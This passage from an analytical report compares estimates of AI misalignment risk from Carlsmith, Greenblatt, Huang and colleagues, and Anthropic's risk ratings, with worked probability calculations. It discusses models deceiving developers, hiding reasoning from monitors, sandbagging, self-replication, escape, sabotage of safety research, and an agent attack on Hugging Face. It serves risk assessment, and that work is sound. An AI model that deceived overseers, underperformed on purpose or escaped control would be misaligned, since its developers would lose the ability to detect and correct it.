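Capability affects several of the premises. It determines when the systems become feasible. Carlsmith lists the limited capabilities of misaligned systems as one reason they might never cause $1 trillion of damage. Capability also affects whether people could still correct the problem after that much damage.

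Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability is loose. It requires a system to beat the best humans at only "some set" of tasks, so a system that did so only at hacking could qualify if it also planned and had strategic awareness. He says he chose to include weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers. He doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The more precise threshold he prefers is much higher and requires machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers.

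Adopting the higher threshold would make the first premise less likely and disempowerment more likely once such systems exist. If the first premise's probability fell from 65% to 45% and the chance of disempowerment stayed at 40%, the total would fall from about 5% to 3.6%. The chance of disempowerment would have to rise to 58% to keep the total at about 5%. An analyst who raised it to 58% but left the first premise at 65% would get 7.4%, by combining the danger of very capable systems with the earlier arrival of weaker ones.

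Redefining the capability mostly moves probability from one premise to another and leaves the actual risk unchanged. A stricter definition also leaves out more catastrophes caused by systems that fall short of it. Carlsmith acknowledges such omissions and treats his total as a lower bound on the probability of power-seeking catastrophes.

Small changes in how a capability is worded can affect a risk estimate as much as the choice of capability. Carlsmith cites a 2017 survey that asked experts how likely machines were to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. The median answer was over 30% or over 50%, depending on how the researchers asked. For "full automation of labor" by the same year, the medians were 3% or 10%. With his other premises unchanged, using 50% for the first premise would give a total risk of about 4%, while using 10% would give 0.8%. He warns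 against giving the survey's figures much weight because the answers were inconsistent.

### Greenblatt's estimate and research speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2025 blog post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, ties risk to how much AI systems speed up AI research.

| Research speed-up | Risk if basically unmitigated |
|---|---|
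| 3 times | 0.25% |
| 10 times | 5% |
| AI research only just fully automated | 25% |

Greenblatt's percentages express how bad he considers a risk. A figure of 5% means about as bad as a 5% chance of an AI takeover, so it can include lesser harms. He uses "basically unmitigated" to mean that the company makes no special effort to deal with severe misalignment that is hard to see, though it still takes precautions that are useful for other reasons. His 25% at full automation is unrelated to the 25% in EleutherAI's model, which is a share of labour.

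Greenblatt gives three reasons for the rise in risk. More capable systems can do more reasoning that nobody can read, which makes it more likely that they strategically deceive their developers without anyone noticing. Companies also use them more and give them more access. Finally, the systems are better at sabotage, escaping, and competing with people for power after an escape.

In the basic risk model's terms, these reasons concern propensity, affordances and capability, so his figures estimate the whole risk. An analyst who took the 5% as the chance that an attempt succeeds and multiplied it by a 10% chance of an attempt would get 0.5% and count propensity twice.

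The same problem affects the trend. The risk rises 20-fold between speed-ups of 3 and 10. If propensity, affordances and capability contributed equally, each would multiply the risk by about 2.7, and only the increase from capability would belong in the capability term. Greenblatt does not estimate the three contributions separately, so the equal split is only an illustration.

Greenblatt's risk figures for each level of research speed-up assume that a system's other capabilities, properties and access are close to what he considers most likely at that level. Research speed-up therefore stands for a whole set of properties. He says the figures are very uncertain and sensitive to the exact properties of the systems. He also expects substantially less risk if models continue to reason in text that people can read. Two models that speed up research equally could thus pose very different risks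 if only one did its planning where monitors could see it.

He gives no figure for a speed-up of 5, but an analyst can interpolate. The calculation here is this report's own arithmetic, not Greenblatt's. It uses log-odds, which keep every estimate between 0% and 100%:

log-odds = ln(risk / (1 − risk))

The log-odds are −5.99 at a speed-up of 3 and −2.94 at a speed-up of 10. A speed-up of 5 is 42% of the way from 3 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, and the point 42% of the way between the two log-odds is −4.70, or a risk of about 0.9%. Using a linear scale for the speed-up instead gives 0.6%, and a straight line between the two risk percentages gives 1.6%. The original figures give no reason to prefer one of these curves, so the 0.9% could easily be wrong by a factor of two even if Greenblatt's estimates were exactly right.

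Errors in measuring the speed-up matter more. An analyst who mistook reported productivity gains for a research speed-up, and extended the logarithmic curve below a speed-up of 3, would estimate the risk at about 0.5% from Anthropic's fourfold gain and 0.04% from the 1.4-fold gain at the bottom of METR's survey, even though both gains could come from the same generation of models.

A direct measure of cyber skill could also change the estimate, even if research speed stayed the same. Suppose half of the 0.25% risk at a speed-up of 3 comes from pathways that require intrusion. If a particular model is three times as likely to succeed at those pathways as Greenblatt assumed, its total risk is 0.5%, twice the estimate based on research speed alone.

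### Huang's score and average test results

Huang and colleagues measure capability with tests instead of describing a future system. Their capability factor has three parts, which cover eight of the study's 29 tasks.

| Part | What the tasks test |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Steps of self-replication; fixing faults in real software |
| Cyber | Security knowledge; solving hacking challenges; writing working exploits |
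| CBRN | Knowledge of hazards; explaining experimental results and failures; designing procedures |

The team averages the task scores within each part, then averages the three parts to get the capability factor C. It calculates the motive factor M and the evasion factor E in the same way, and multiplies:

score = M × C × E

Within each factor, averaging lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. Self-replication is one of two tasks in one of three parts, so it has a weight of one-sixth in C. If a model scored 0.5 on all eight capability tasks and then lost all ability to replicate, C would fall from 0.5 to 0.42 and the overall score by 17%, but the model's chance of success on a pathway that required self-replication would fall to zero.

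The CBRN tests add little information about differences between models. Scores on them ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74, which can change C by no more than about 0.05. Including them can also hide differences in other capabilities. If one model scores 0.2 on autonomy, 0.2 on cyber skill and 0.6 on CBRN, and another scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the second model's average is 2.3 times the first's. Without the CBRN tests, it would be four times as high. That is probably a better guide to the risk of escape, since a model does not need CBRN knowledge to leave a company's servers.

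The whole score's correlation with failure rates is 0.84 across models and 0.57 across model-scenario pairs. Squaring these figures shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models but only 32% of the variation between pairs. Averaging over 20 scenarios removes much of the detail an analyst would need to judge a particular pathway.

The higher correlation also comes from only 13 models. If the models were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.95. Five are from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

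The team concludes that capability alone cannot explain the risk, but it does not report how strongly C by itself correlates with the failure rates. The other two factors would have added very little if that correlation were 0.80, and a great deal if it were 0.30. The comparison of GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro supports the team's conclusion for those two models, but it is not enough to determine which case holds across all 13.

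Capability and motive are also hard to separate in these data. In the Qwen models that the team tested both with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning raised motive scores by 18% to 33% and usually raised capability too. A capability score could therefore predict failures partly because it correlates with propensity.

The mitigation experiment is better evidence that the outcome can change while general competence stays nearly constant. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against its worst tendencies and told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. The failure rate fell from 32% to 22%, while the model's average on five general benchmarks fell only from 86.2 to 85.7. The experiment covered only one model. The benchmarks did not test cyber intrusion or self-replication, so the training may have changed those skills.

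The scenarios encourage misbehaviour. In one, the system prompt tells an agent to save a copy of an exploit in a hidden folder before deleting the original, so a model that does this may simply be following instructions. The failure rates are therefore poor estimates of how often models would start such attempts in ordinary use. They are better evidence of whether a model can carry out the harmful task and evade the monitor (GPT-4.1 in these tests).

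The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, but Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases, which shows why an analyst should not treat the score as a probability.

### Anthropic's ratings and the ability to act unseen

Anthropic rates the risk from its models in words instead of percentages.

| Published | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
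| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model | Low |

The first two ratings are for sabotage risk, which Anthropic defines as the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The July wording comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings later rose from "very low" in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) to "low".

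Readers cannot tell from the labels "very low" and "low" how much the risk increased. The change could be a doubling or a rise from one chance in a million to one in a thousand. The labels also describe different groups of models, so "very low" in July does not necessarily conflict with "low" in August.

Anthropic's 2025 case for rating Opus 4's sabotage risk as very low depended heavily on the model's general incompetence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out Anthropic's three main claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work; that it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to; and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that remained stable across conversations.

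METR agreed with the overall rating and with the claim about unreliability. It thought a very expensive setup, such as voting among 1,000 attempts, might let Opus 4 do hour-long software tasks reliably, but even that would probably have been far below the general capability needed for serious sabotage. METR had more doubts about hidden reasoning, because a model might act on a misaligned goal without writing it down. It also noted that a model could have strategic reasons to appear less capable than it was.

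The claim that models are generally incompetent has become harder to rely on as they take on longer tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, lists opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action among the relevant capabilities. These are much closer to the skills needed for a hidden attempt than the abilities measured by a general software score are.

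Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as very low risk. It notes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and has no new concerning alignment properties, and also considers covert capability. Comparing overall competence alone would not be enough, since a new model could be equally competent on average but much better at hiding what it does.

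Covert capability is even more important in the August report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report's most important claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Anthropic rates known kinds of misalignment as highly likely because staff have seen examples. It still gives a low overall rating because it argues that these kinds would cause little harm and that staff would probably stop them.

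Several of the report's other claims depend on covert capability being weak. Anthropic's staff have not seen a model secretly pursue a severe misaligned goal, and the company treats this as evidence that no such goal exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the company can detect such behavior. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert skills, and that tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance only to about 4% if the tests would miss 80% of such models, compared with about 0.5% if they would miss 10%.

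METR (2026) raised a related concern in its review of the Opus 4.6 report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and thought other misbehaviour might have gone undetected. It recommended investigating more deeply whether models recognise tests and whether they disguise misaligned reasoning.

The August report also makes a broader argument about competence. Each of its eight pathways to catastrophe would require a model to get many things right, and Anthropic thinks current models cannot yet do so. Unlike the claim about covert skill, this argument could hold even if monitoring were poor. But *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it as more of a heuristic than an argument. It could weaken quickly if models improved at the one step where their attempts usually failed.

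Anthropic had argued that severe misalignment would probably be obvious, partly because models it had deliberately trained to misbehave were not subtle. It became less confident in this after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack demonstrated cyber skill, but it matters here mainly as evidence that models might behave in severely misaligned ways without anyone training them to.

A rating based on cyber skill alone would probably have risen sooner, because Mythos Preview was already ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's cyber index when Anthropic still rated Opus 5 as very low risk in July. Neither approach is obviously wrong, since cyber skill matters more for stealing weights and covert skill matters more for corrupting safety research over many months.

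### Two readings of autumn 2026 models

How risky the models available in autumn 2026 appear depends heavily on which capability is used. Measured by research speed-up, they appear to pose little risk. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Greenblatt's scale starts at a speed-up of 3, where he puts the risk at 0.25%. Extending the logarithmic curve down to 2 gives about 0.09%, although he makes no estimate for systems that weak.

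At least one model appears much more dangerous when judged by cyber skill, because OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level in its framework. The evidence on research speed comes from Anthropic and the cyber designation comes from OpenAI, so they don't show how much Astra speeds up research at OpenAI or how much cyber skill Anthropic's models have.

The two measurements would not contradict each other even if they described the same model. Greenblatt's figures are based on a typical combination of skills at each research speed-up. A model that becomes exceptionally good at intrusion before research has doubled in speed does not have that combination, so his scale could understate its risk.

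Bottlenecks in a company's research, such as code review, would not slow an agent that broke into another company's servers. The low reading also does not reflect the access companies already give their agents, which could be greater than Greenblatt expected at this speed-up.

Evaluators also lack a precise measure of research capability to replace the speed-up. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it because models had reached the limit of its best task-based tests. Two models could get nearly full marks on such tests and still differ greatly in how much research they could do without help.

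The low reading could also be too high, because Greenblatt's figures assume no special effort against hidden misalignment, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI do monitor their agents. An analyst estimating the risk inside one of these companies would have to adjust for those safeguards, and could reasonably reach a lower figure than his even for a model with unusual cyber skill.

The cyber reading leaves out whether a model would attempt an intrusion and whether it could keep control afterward. METR's assessment of company agents suggests that earlier in the year they could not yet sustain a large rogue deployment against determined opposition.

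An analyst can use both kinds of evidence by changing only the step that the cyber result measures. Suppose a typical model at this research speed has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular target and, once inside, a 1% chance of keeping control, so its chance of success is 0.05%. A model with a 60% chance of breaking in would have a 0.6% chance of success, which is 12 times as high but still small. If its cyber skill also raised the chance of keeping control to 5%, its chance of success would be 3%.

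These numbers are invented, but they show where the two readings need better evidence. The first model would gain 20-fold from perfect intrusion skill, and the second less than twofold. Further cyber tests of the second model would therefore matter much less than a test of how long it could keep its access against a security team that knew it was there.

The cyber designation is less informative about sabotage inside an AI company, because a model that already does safety research may not need to break into anything. Research speed-up is a somewhat better guide, since a company that gets more help from AI probably gives its models more of the research to do. But a model could corrupt one important safety experiment without making research any faster, so a direct test of sabotage would be more informative than either measure.
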